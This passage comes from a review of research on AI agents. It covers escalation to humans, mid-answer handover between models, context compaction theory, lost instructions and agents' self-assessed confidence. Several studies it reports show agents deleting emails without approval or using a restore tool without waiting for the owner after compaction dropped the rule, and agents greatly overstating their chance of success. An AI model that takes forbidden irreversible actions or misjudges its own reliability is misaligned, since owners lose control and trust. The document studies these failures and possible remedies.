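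The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, so it excludes misspecification. A set containing every computable model would make that assumption safe, but the calculation would be intractable, so a practical agent would need a smaller set. If its models describe emails only by sender, age and topic, none of them can represent that reward stops when the agent deletes an email covered by a court order, and even extreme pessimism will not protect that email.

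### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how rarely an agent can ask for help and still be safe. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all steps. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

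Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the situations into sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose an agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Even if the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess is only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

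Two assumptions make the problem solvable. One is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes aren't catastrophic. The other, local generalisation, is that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

added risk ≤ *L* × distance between the two situations

The agent learns a default policy by asking a mentor at random moments what to do. Before it takes an action the policy recommends, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action, and it asks again if that situation is too different from the current one. The default policy keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps them small. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks and the gap between its safety and the mentor's both shrink to zero.

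An agent could satisfy this guarantee without achieving anything useful, so Plaut and colleagues also prove a result about reward in the 2025 paper. Under similar assumptions, the same algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's, even if the agent can never return to an earlier state. No algorithm could guarantee this without help or prior knowledge, because one untried action might lead to permanent success and another to permanent failure, and the agent could not tell which was which beforehand.

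The number of questions is a serious limitation. The bound on questions over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask on about 3% of them with one dimension and 53% with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

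Their agent must also measure distances perfectly, a requirement they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two emails have the same sender, age and topic, but the court order covers only one. An agent that records nothing else will measure the distance between them as zero. If the mentor has approved deleting the unprotected email, the agent will delete the protected one without asking. Both theories therefore help only with dangers that an agent can represent but hasn't met.

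### How language models decide

Language models apply very different thresholds for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

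They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Qwen3.5-9B it was 56%, and for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B it was 81%. Llama 3.3 70B's threshold was above 100%, so the model would usually escalate even with a perfect rule. The prompt didn't state any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But replacing one model with another from the same family could greatly change how often a company's agent asks for help.

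When a model isn't given the accuracy figure, its rate of escalation implies an estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but its individual estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tested two models on a version in which a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, so the model should escalate when its chance of error exceeds 25%. The table shows how often each made the cheaper choice:

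| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extended reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

A model can't determine the threshold without the costs, so the second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison. When the prompt included the costs, extended reasoning improved Qwen3.5-9B's choices by 14.9 points and GPT-5-mini's by 11.3.

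Fine-tuning worked even better, but only with an accuracy figure in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result is above 1. For example, with 91% accuracy and a ratio of 20, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it wasn't trained on. When they removed the accuracy figure from two of the tasks, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, but still did the arithmetic correctly. An agent sorting an inbox would rarely have an accuracy figure, so it would need to estimate its own chance of error, which this training didn't teach.

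### Handing over partway through an answer

A model can also hand over before finishing an answer. Shaikh considers a small model that can pass a question to a larger one at any token. As the small model writes, a separate predictor uses signs such as the model's uncertainty about each next token to estimate *b*, the probability that the finished answer will be right.

Let *q* be the larger model's chance of being right, *L* the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further token, and *r* the number of tokens left. Handing over costs γ + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and finishing costs *r*κ + (1 − *b*)*L*. Handing over is therefore cheaper when:

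*b* < *q* − γ/*L* + *r*κ/*L*

In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.9, *L* is 1, γ is 0.15, κ is 0.002 and each answer has 40 tokens. The threshold is about 0.83 at the first token and 0.75 at the last. Because the small model is right only 60% of the time, *b* starts below the threshold, and the system hands over 62% of questions at the first token.

This rule hands over too soon because it ignores what the next token might reveal. The optimal stopping rule works backwards from the last token and compares the loss from handing over now with the expected loss from waiting for one more token. Because waiting for a token adds little loss, the optimal rule's threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, when it jumps to 0.75. In the simulation, the optimal rule raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0% and reduced the share of questions handed over from 68% to 40%.

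A better rule can't make up for bad estimates. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over 37% of questions instead of 47%, because these failures looked confident.

Shaikh then tried a simpler version, with a constant threshold, on 257 programming problems. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters and the larger one 7 billion. Of three predictions published in advance, two held:

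- Handing over partway through was more efficient than waiting for a complete answer. It reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens.
- The estimates improved as the small model wrote more. The chance that the predictor rated a random success above a random failure rose from 51% to 76%.

Shaikh did not test the third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as the estimates became less accurate. Shaikh also tested only one pair of models and counted every token equally, although the larger model's tokens take more computation. The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 problems that the smaller one got wrong, so handing those over would have used more computation without producing a correct answer.

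### What to hand over, and what to do meanwhile

Different models generally can't read each other's internal states, so Shaikh's handover is written as text. It includes the partial reasoning, intermediate results, past tool calls and their results, and any retrieved evidence. The larger model has to process all of this, so asking it for help takes more computation.

A person needs a shorter message. An email agent could list the emails it proposes to delete, explain why, say whether the owner could recover them, and state what it couldn't determine. It should also link to the original emails, since its summary may omit a detail that would change the owner's answer. If the agent only asked for permission to continue, the owner would have to repeat its work or approve blindly.

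While it waits, the agent can read more emails, prepare lists and take steps that are easy to reverse, such as adding labels. Even a reversible step can do lasting harm, though. Moving an email, for example, could cause the owner to miss a deadline. Before it continues working, the agent should save its state, including the question and the fact that nobody has answered it. If compaction kept the list of proposed deletions but dropped the pending question, the agent might treat the list as approved. If the owner answers a day later, the agent should check that the answer still applies to the current inbox.

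### The burden of questions

Critics object that the burden of frequent questions outweighs the damage they prevent, and that they train people to approve without reading. This habit makes each question less useful. If the owner notices only a fifth of the agent's errors, a question prevents only a fifth of the expected damage. In the earlier example, asking would then be worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 10%, not 2%. An overly cautious agent could even become less safe by wearing out the person who checks its work.

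Usage data shows that many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it carry out every action without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions. These figures don't show that people approve requests without reading them, because the agent doesn't request approval in those sessions. Part of the increase may come from cautious users giving up before they reach 750 sessions.

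Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems wrong. Some of them may therefore have moved from approving actions to watching for problems. Watching works only if they can stop the agent in time, and Yue's orders from her phone had no effect. The same article reports that Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

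In a passage quoted by jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent looks for another route when blocked. Anthropic, which sells the product, says the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its own tests. Such a check is best suited to commands that are dangerous in themselves. Deleting an email is an ordinary command, so the check could identify it as a mistake only if it had access to the owner's instruction to wait.

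Supporters of asking can reply that an agent can ask less often without giving up the safeguard, for example by grouping similar cases. If one question counts as a loss of 2 and settles 100 deletions, it is worth asking when the average chance of error exceeds 0.02%, provided the owner can judge the emails as a group. The agent can also move emails to a recoverable bin and save its questions for permanent deletions. It should store the answers where compaction can't remove them, or it will have to repeat its questions.

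## Whether an agent can know what to keep before it knows what it will need

When an agent stores its owner's answers where compaction can't remove them, it assumes that it will need them later. Abstraction and summarisation rely on many such assumptions. An agent that has reduced each email to a keep-or-delete mark can't say what a plumber charged, and one that has kept only a summary can't recover a detail the summary omits. Continual learning also requires an early choice, because training determines what the weights retain before anyone asks for it. Long contexts and outside storage postpone the choice by keeping the original text until a question arrives, but the model must then read a very long input well or search for the right passage.

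*ReadAgent*, a 2024 method described in *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), divides a document into pages and writes a short gist of each before it sees any question, then looks up the original pages it needs when a question arrives. On three reading tests, this let a model handle texts 3.5 to 20 times longer than it otherwise could. If a gist omits a detail, though, the model can't use that detail to find the page.

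### Compaction as a game

Tirmazi and colleagues model the problem as two games. In both, an opponent fixes a set of items, such as the facts in an agent's history, and the agent compacts them to fit a budget of *B* bits. The agent sees the question only after compacting the items and must answer it from the compacted version alone.

In the Context Selection Game, the agent can only choose which items to keep, as a scaffold does when it deletes old messages. In the Context Generation Game, it can write any message that fits the budget, as a model does when it writes a summary. Codex and Gemini CLI compact their context by generation, while Claude Code and OpenCode combine generation with selection.

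Generating a new message sometimes takes much less space than keeping a selection of the original items. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent will have to report exactly which of them it has seen. A written message can use one bit per possible item, 1 for seen and 0 for unseen, which takes 1,024 bits. An agent that can only keep or drop items needs 10,240 bits if it has seen them all. It can't drop some items and let the smaller set stand for the full one, because that smaller set already has to stand for the case where the agent saw only those items. With *n* possible items, the message takes *n* bits and the kept items take up to *n* log₂ *n* bits.

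The main theorem connects the Generation Game to an older problem. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it that Alice doesn't know. She can send him one message, and he can't reply. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an acceptable error rate. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest adequate summary has the same length.

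The proof is short. The model that writes the summary does Alice's job, and the model that later reads it does Bob's. So any compaction method is also a method for Alice and Bob, with the same message length and errors, and vice versa. The result is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the communication complexity of many kinds of question.

An agent therefore only needs to know what kinds of question might come, not which one will. If it also knows how likely each kind is, it can use its bits on the common ones and accept errors on the rare ones. Keeping errors low on every possible question takes at least as many bits as that approach, and often more.

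### Packages and future security warnings

Tirmazi and colleagues give an example in which the best possible summary saves almost no space. A coding agent scans a program and records the *N* outside packages it uses. After compaction, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them.

The user's list might contain a single package, and it could be any package at all. To be right every time, the agent must be able to say yes or no for every possible name, so its summary has to determine the recorded set exactly. If each name takes *m* bits, the summary needs at least:

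*N* × (*m* − log₂ *N*)

For 1,000 packages with 64-bit names, that is about 54,000 bits. Simply storing the names takes 64,000.

An agent that can tolerate some errors can do better with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each item, several fixed formulas pick positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check a name later, it looks at the positions for that name. If any of them is 0, the name was never added. If all of them are 1, the name was probably added, although other items may have set those bits. With a false-positive rate of ε, the filter takes about 1.44 × *N* × log₂(1/ε) bits. For 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, this is:

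1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64 ≈ 143,000 bits, or about 18 kB

That is fewer than ten bits per item, however long the names are. But the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of packages the user asks about at once. If the program uses none of the 100 packages on a list, the filter has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance at about 1% for a list of 10,000 packages, the false-positive rate must be one in a million, and the filter grows to about 54 kB. If the list can be any length, the filter needs about as much space as the names.

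The bound applies only to what the agent keeps in its context. A real coding agent could usually reread the list of packages from the program's files, so it wouldn't need to remember them. An agent that learned the same names in conversation would have to remember them, because it would have no file to reread.

### When the agent knows the kind of question

Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service, using Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses (about 500,000 tokens) into the context and told the model that after compaction it would only have to say whether a given address was on the list. They then asked 200 questions, half about addresses on the list, and repeated the test with three different samples.

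The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%. A model that always answered no would have been wrong 50% of the time. With the full list still in its context, Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong 2% of the time, so compaction caused nearly all the errors.

The model's summaries described the addresses in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, genealogy sites and Canadian hockey, rather than recording each one. They were also only about 14,000 bits long, or less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter of that size would be wrong about a third of the time, so the short length explains part of the failure. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would have been ten times as long.

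A longer summary might not have helped much, because a model would also have to calculate the positions in a Bloom filter correctly. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a language model can do this reliably, and suggest that a separate tool could maintain the filter. They tested only one service on one task, so another model or prompt might do better. Still, the model kept almost nothing that would help to answer the question, even though the kind of question was known exactly in advance.

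The theory has three limits that matter for real agents. First, it measures summaries in bits and leaves out computation, so a short summary may exist that no model could write or use. But when the theory shows that a summary needs a certain number of bits, no model can manage with fewer.

It also covers only one compaction, which is the most favourable case, since further compactions can only lose more.

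Finally, the theorem assumes that the question doesn't depend on the summary. In a real session it often does, because the user responds to what the agent did after compaction. This might make the questions easier to answer if the conversation stays on subjects the summary covers, or harder if the user asks about whatever the agent seems to have forgotten.

### Using the current question as a guide

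An agent usually compacts its context in the middle of a task, so it could keep what the current question requires and assume that later questions will be similar. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tests this on MultiRC, a set of passages with several questions about each. In one method, a model estimates the probability that the current question requires each sentence, and keeps the sentences with the highest probabilities. The model then answers that question and others it hadn't seen when it chose the sentences.

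This method and two others beat random deletion on the current question, but none showed a detectable average advantage on the unseen later questions. Those questions benefited only when they depended on the same evidence as the current one.

Successive steps of a task often rely on the same evidence. A programmer fixing a bug will probably need the same files and error messages an hour later, so a summary written for the current step should work fairly well for the next one. It is less likely to help if the user changes the subject, or to preserve a rule that the current step doesn't involve.

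### Why benchmark scores barely change

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* shows how well ordinary summaries work when the task stays the same. It compares agents on three demanding benchmarks, in which they reproduce machine-learning research (PaperBench), rebuild a program they can run but whose source code they can't see (ProgramBench), and train a small language model within ten hours (PostTrainBench). All the agents used OpenCode, a scaffold that compacted the context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

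Agents compact much more often when the threshold is low. At 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run, but at 380,000 no model averaged more than two. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about 1 million tokens, each scored about the same at every threshold. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

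The experiment could have missed a moderate effect in the newer models. It covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs for each task and setting, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted.

None of the alternatives to ordinary summaries did better, and some did worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error. Deleting old reasoning before summarising had the same effect on GPT-5.4. So developers can't assume that a method that works for one model will work for another.

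According to the paper, this is because these benchmarks set a fixed goal and let the agent save its work on disk. After compaction, the agent can reread its files and recover most of what the summary left out. The earlier results on partly repaired software support this explanation, since the files alone were enough to finish most of those tasks. Compaction would do much more harm on a task such as OOLONG-Pairs, where nearly every line of the input affects the answer.

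### What the summaries leave out

Rules about how to do the work often exist only in the conversation. In ProgramBench, the first message forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything other than its own implementation. Despite explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have no source to restore it from.

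The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

These differences may also explain part of the increase over time. The GPT models compacted most often, so they account for more of the later summaries, and they also dropped the most rules.

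The same paper examines 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when the agent compacted its context. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% when a second model judged the same summaries. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requests for features, such as a button or a warning message. They dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as files the agent shouldn't touch.

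The paper suggests that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. The current step gives it a reason to keep the instruction describing the feature it is building, but not the instruction to pause, because it can keep building without it.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses. They inserted 15 kinds of instruction into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% on average. The difference is probably due mainly to how they built the histories. For their chat test, they joined an average of 128 unrelated conversations and usually put the instruction in the first one. A person summarising that history might also have judged the instruction irrelevant by the end.

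That can't be the whole explanation, though. Another of their tests used single, continuous research sessions, and gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of the instructions when it summarized sessions it had produced itself. In a further test on 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%. Most of the models tested were smaller than those in the real coding sessions. History length also mattered, and retention reached about 90% in one of the tests when histories were 10,000 tokens long.

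### Separating compaction from the loss of a rule

If an agent breaks a rule that compaction removed from its context, the removal may not be the cause. The agent might have lost track of the task, or it might have broken the rule anyway. Three of the 2026 studies allow a comparison between agents whose compacted context still contained the rule and agents whose context didn't.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave five models ordinary office and technical tasks that limited what the models could do. In one task, the agent had to investigate a failed software release and prepare to restore the previous version, but wait for the release owner's approval before changing anything. The agent's test of the older version then failed, and a tool that could directly restore that version became available. When the agent worked from a summary that included the goal and the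 tool but not the need for approval, it used the tool, but the same model asked the owner when the summary also included the rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, made a similar comparison with company rules, such as never emailing people outside the firm. With the model GLM-5.1, Chen took a summary that omitted the rule and then put the rule back without changing anything else. The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a looser comparison, between the 75 sessions in which the summary dropped the order to wait and the 25 in which it survived. The table shows how often agents broke the rule:

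| Study | No compaction | Compacted, rule present | Compacted, rule missing | How the rule went missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, four kinds of task | 0% | 0% | 87% | The researchers left it out |
| Chen, GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 60% | The researchers left it out |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 0% | 8% | 37% | The summarising model dropped it |

All three rows suggest that the cause was the missing rule rather than the shortening itself. The first two are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled whether the rule was present, but they don't show how often rules go missing in practice. Ying and colleagues also chose the four kinds of task because those tasks had produced many violations before. Across all ten kinds in that part of the study, the violation rate was 62% without the rule and 0% with it.

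In Chen's main experiment, models wrote their own summaries. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but broke it in 30% of cases after compaction. Chen forced the summaries to be much shorter than those real coding agents usually write, which makes them more likely to omit the rule. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%.

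The model that wrote the summaries mattered more than the model that acted. Three different agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. A careful agent can therefore break a rule because another model left it out of the summary.

Losing a rule does the most harm when the agent wouldn't follow it by default. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points. For prohibitions that models tend to respect anyway, such as the one against disclosing social security numbers, the increase was 6 points. An order to wait before deleting emails is more like the spending limit, since deleting emails is a normal part of tidying an inbox.

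### How often a missing rule causes harm

In ordinary work, agents break dropped rules much less often than these experiments might suggest. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* checked what agents did between each ProgramBench compaction and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of those it had kept (3 of 1,040). In the real coding sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped instructions that became relevant again (7 of 24) and 19% of the kept ones (26 of 137). As expected, agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

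The timing also shows that agents break rules for reasons other than losing the task description in compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in twelve ProgramBench runs, and in ten of them it did so before the first compaction, when the whole task description was still in the context.

These results are compatible with the controlled experiments because a missing rule causes harm only if the agent later has both an opportunity and a reason to break it. Ying and colleagues made the forbidden action available just when it looked like the obvious next step. When they removed that opportunity, agents without the rule never broke it. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped instructions that could be checked never became relevant again.

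If agents had broken the 24 relevant dropped instructions at the same 19% rate as the preserved ones, they would have committed four or five violations instead of seven. By this estimate, losing the instructions accounts for roughly two or three extra violations among 269 instructions. Such a low rate may be acceptable when the instructions concern coding style, but not when the agent can permanently delete an inbox or restore the wrong version of a company's software.

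### Keeping instructions outside the summary

One remedy is pinning, which means keeping instructions word for word in a separate part of the context and restoring them after every compaction. The agent doesn't have to predict the next question, because it is usually clear from an instruction when it applies. An agent that reads "don't delete anything until I confirm" can tell that the sentence will matter for every later deletion.

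In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations after compaction from 30% to 0% across all seven models. It didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99% of the permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens. The real coding sessions contained about six active instructions each, so pinning all six would take fewer than 300 tokens if each were that long.

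Chen pinned rules that were already known, but a real scaffold first has to find them. Wang and colleagues used a separate model call to extract instructions from the history and append them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions, and models complied in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. Asking the summarising model to pay attention to instructions worked less well, preserving fewer than 40% in the chat test, compared with 90.3% for the separate call.

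Pinning fails when there is no clear sentence to keep, which is why Chen excludes implicit rules. If a user twice restores an email from her sister that the agent archived, she has made a preference clear without stating it. A quotation can also lose its meaning once the surrounding conversation is gone. "Leave the second one alone" is useless if the agent no longer has the list.

Instructions can also expire. If the owner tells the agent to wait until she confirms, and then confirms, a scaffold that keeps pinning the first message will make the agent ask again. If the scaffold removes the message too soon, for example after she approves only one batch of deletions, the agent may delete the rest without permission. The scaffold therefore has to track changes to the instructions, which requires judging what each new message means.

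An agent may also break an instruction that is still in its context. In the inbox experiment, agents made fewer unapproved deletions when the order to wait was restated after compaction, but they still made some. In another part of the study by Ying and colleagues, agents with the full rules in their context broke them in 9.3% of the cases where they had an opportunity. A program that blocks irreversible actions, such as deletion, until the owner approves them would be safer than a reminder.

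Pinning also doesn't protect ordinary facts. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. In its example, a summary correctly says that the cancer drug erlotinib is effective against several related enzymes, but omits the measurements of how strongly it affects each one. The agent can't pin every measurement without keeping most of the text, and it can't tell from a measurement whether someone will ask for it.

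For facts like these, the agent needs access to the original source. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a simple version of this, in which the scaffold saved the full history to a file before each compaction and the summary included its location. This didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The file had little to add because most of the useful information in those tasks was already on disk. A fairer test would use questions about details that existed only in the conversation and check whether the agent realised it needed to open the file.

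## Whether an agent can tell that its context is overloaded

A saved history helps only if the agent notices that something is missing and opens it. Asking for help, searching storage and compacting at the right moment also depend on the agent noticing a problem. An overloaded context may contain more text than the model uses well, or it may have been compacted so heavily that it lacks something the agent needs. If Yue's account is right, her agent kept deleting and gave no sign that an instruction had disappeared.

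### What a scaffold can count

A scaffold can track the number of tokens in the context, the number of compactions, the length of each tool result and how often the agent has repeated an action. These measurements don't show how well the model is using the text or which facts a summary has lost, so someone has to infer those from the agent's behaviour.

The scaffold can also show the model its token count, as MemGPT does when it warns that the context is about 70% full. This gives the model time to save its notes, but it measures only the space left, and an agent's performance can decline well before the window is full. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played Pokémon Blue with a window of at least 1 million tokens. Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even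 though a token count would still have shown nearly 90% of the window free. Google calls the observation anecdotal, but it agrees with later measurements of context rot.

A short context can also cause trouble. In an article for O'Reilly, Drew Breunig describes a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B failed a query when given descriptions of 46 tools but succeeded with 19, although all 46 descriptions fit easily in its 16,000-token window. He also cites researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce who split complete prompts into several messages containing the same information. Scores fell by 39% on average, and the researchers blamed early wrong answers that stayed in the conversation and misled the model later.

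The length of a single tool result can be a more specific warning. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in real software, reports that most models succeeded less often when a tool returned an overlong output, even though many of those tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices. This doesn't prove that length caused the failures, because the runs with long outputs may have involved different tasks. A scaffold can catch an overlong output and save it to a file before the model reads it.

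### Repetition and contradiction

Repeated actions are easy to detect but hard to interpret. The Pokémon scaffold recorded how often the agent had visited each square of the map, so it could have flagged an agent walking in circles. But after losing one battle, the agent spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon, and this repetitive work helped it win the rematch. On another occasion it was trapped on a road and spent four hours trying different ways out before it thought of flying. A loop detector could easily flag the useful training and miss the failed escape attempts. Tracking progress would work better where the scaffold can measure it, for example by counting the emails still to sort.

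A scaffold can also compare the agent's statements with a reliable record. The Pokémon agent spent many hours looking for a tea item that exists only in later remakes of the game, and a check against the original game's list of items would have exposed the mistake. Errors like this are hard for the agent to correct by itself because once a false statement enters its goals and summaries, the agent rereads it on every later turn. Google's report calls this context poisoning.

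Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini acted as a critic, reading the agent's context and looking for mistakes, but the report lists this critic as one cause of the agent's fixations. The critic read the same false goals and summaries as the agent, so it probably had little basis for rejecting them.

Comparing statements with files also can't reveal an omission. A summary without the order to wait contradicts nothing in the inbox.

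### The agent's own confidence

A scaffold can prompt the model at every step to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Researchers usually score such estimates by AUROC, the chance that a random successful run gets a higher estimate than a random failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that took up to 80 tool calls. At the end of a run, the model's stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the probabilities of the model's words exceeded 0.60. If an alarm had flagged every run with stated confidence below 80% at the halfway point, 68% of the flagged runs would have been failures, compared with 62% of all runs. With the same alarm at the end, 95%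 of the runs it flagged would have been failures, but it would have caught only 46% of all failures.

They suggest that confidence midway through a run is uninformative because agents keep changing direction. On one of the three benchmarks, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 changes. An estimate made on the tenth step often concerns a line of search that the agent has dropped by the twentieth. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions have lasting effects and agents change direction less, the halfway AUROC was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

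Li, Yu and colleagues recommend waiting until a research run ends and restarting it if confidence is low. In their tests, this produced more correct answers than having the agent stop and reflect midway, with a similar number of steps. An agent can safely repeat web searches, but restarting an inbox cleanup won't recover emails it has permanently deleted.

The estimates are also far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then estimated the chance of success, either from part of the run or from the finished code:

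| Model | Actual success | Estimate 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | From finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the decline is weak evidence of growing awareness of trouble. For the finished code, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, much lower than the 0.79 to 0.87 that agents reached at the end of command-line tasks in the study by Li, Yu and colleagues. Part of the difference may be because those agents had run commands and seen the results, while the reviewers could read the code but not run it.

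Telling the reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad code almost equally (by 11 and 12 points), so that reviewer became more pessimistic but no better at identifying failures. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 16 points for bad code and 8 for good, but with only 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

Training can improve self-prediction. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state its chance of eventual success at each step. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for the estimate is:

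1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

With this reward, a model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.79 if it states 30%, but only 0.43 if it states 90%. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

The step number and the length of the model's output explain much of that gain. A formula that used only those two quantities did better than the trained model's confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, so it had learned something more. In another experiment, with a live agent, it mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A model that identifies hard tasks from the first step may therefore still fail to detect overload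 that develops during an attempt.

### Disagreement between samples

Another option is to run the model several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of trouble. Li, Yu and colleagues tried ten measures of disagreement, with eight runs per question. The model's stated confidence at the end of a run was a better guide than any of these measures on the two web-search benchmarks, but some of them did better on a set of expert-level questions. All ten need completed runs, so the agent does eight times the work before it gets a warning.

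Agreement among samples is also weak evidence when they all start from the same context, because they can all be missing the same information. Likewise, a vote among sub-agents can't restore an instruction none of them received.

### Questions with known answers

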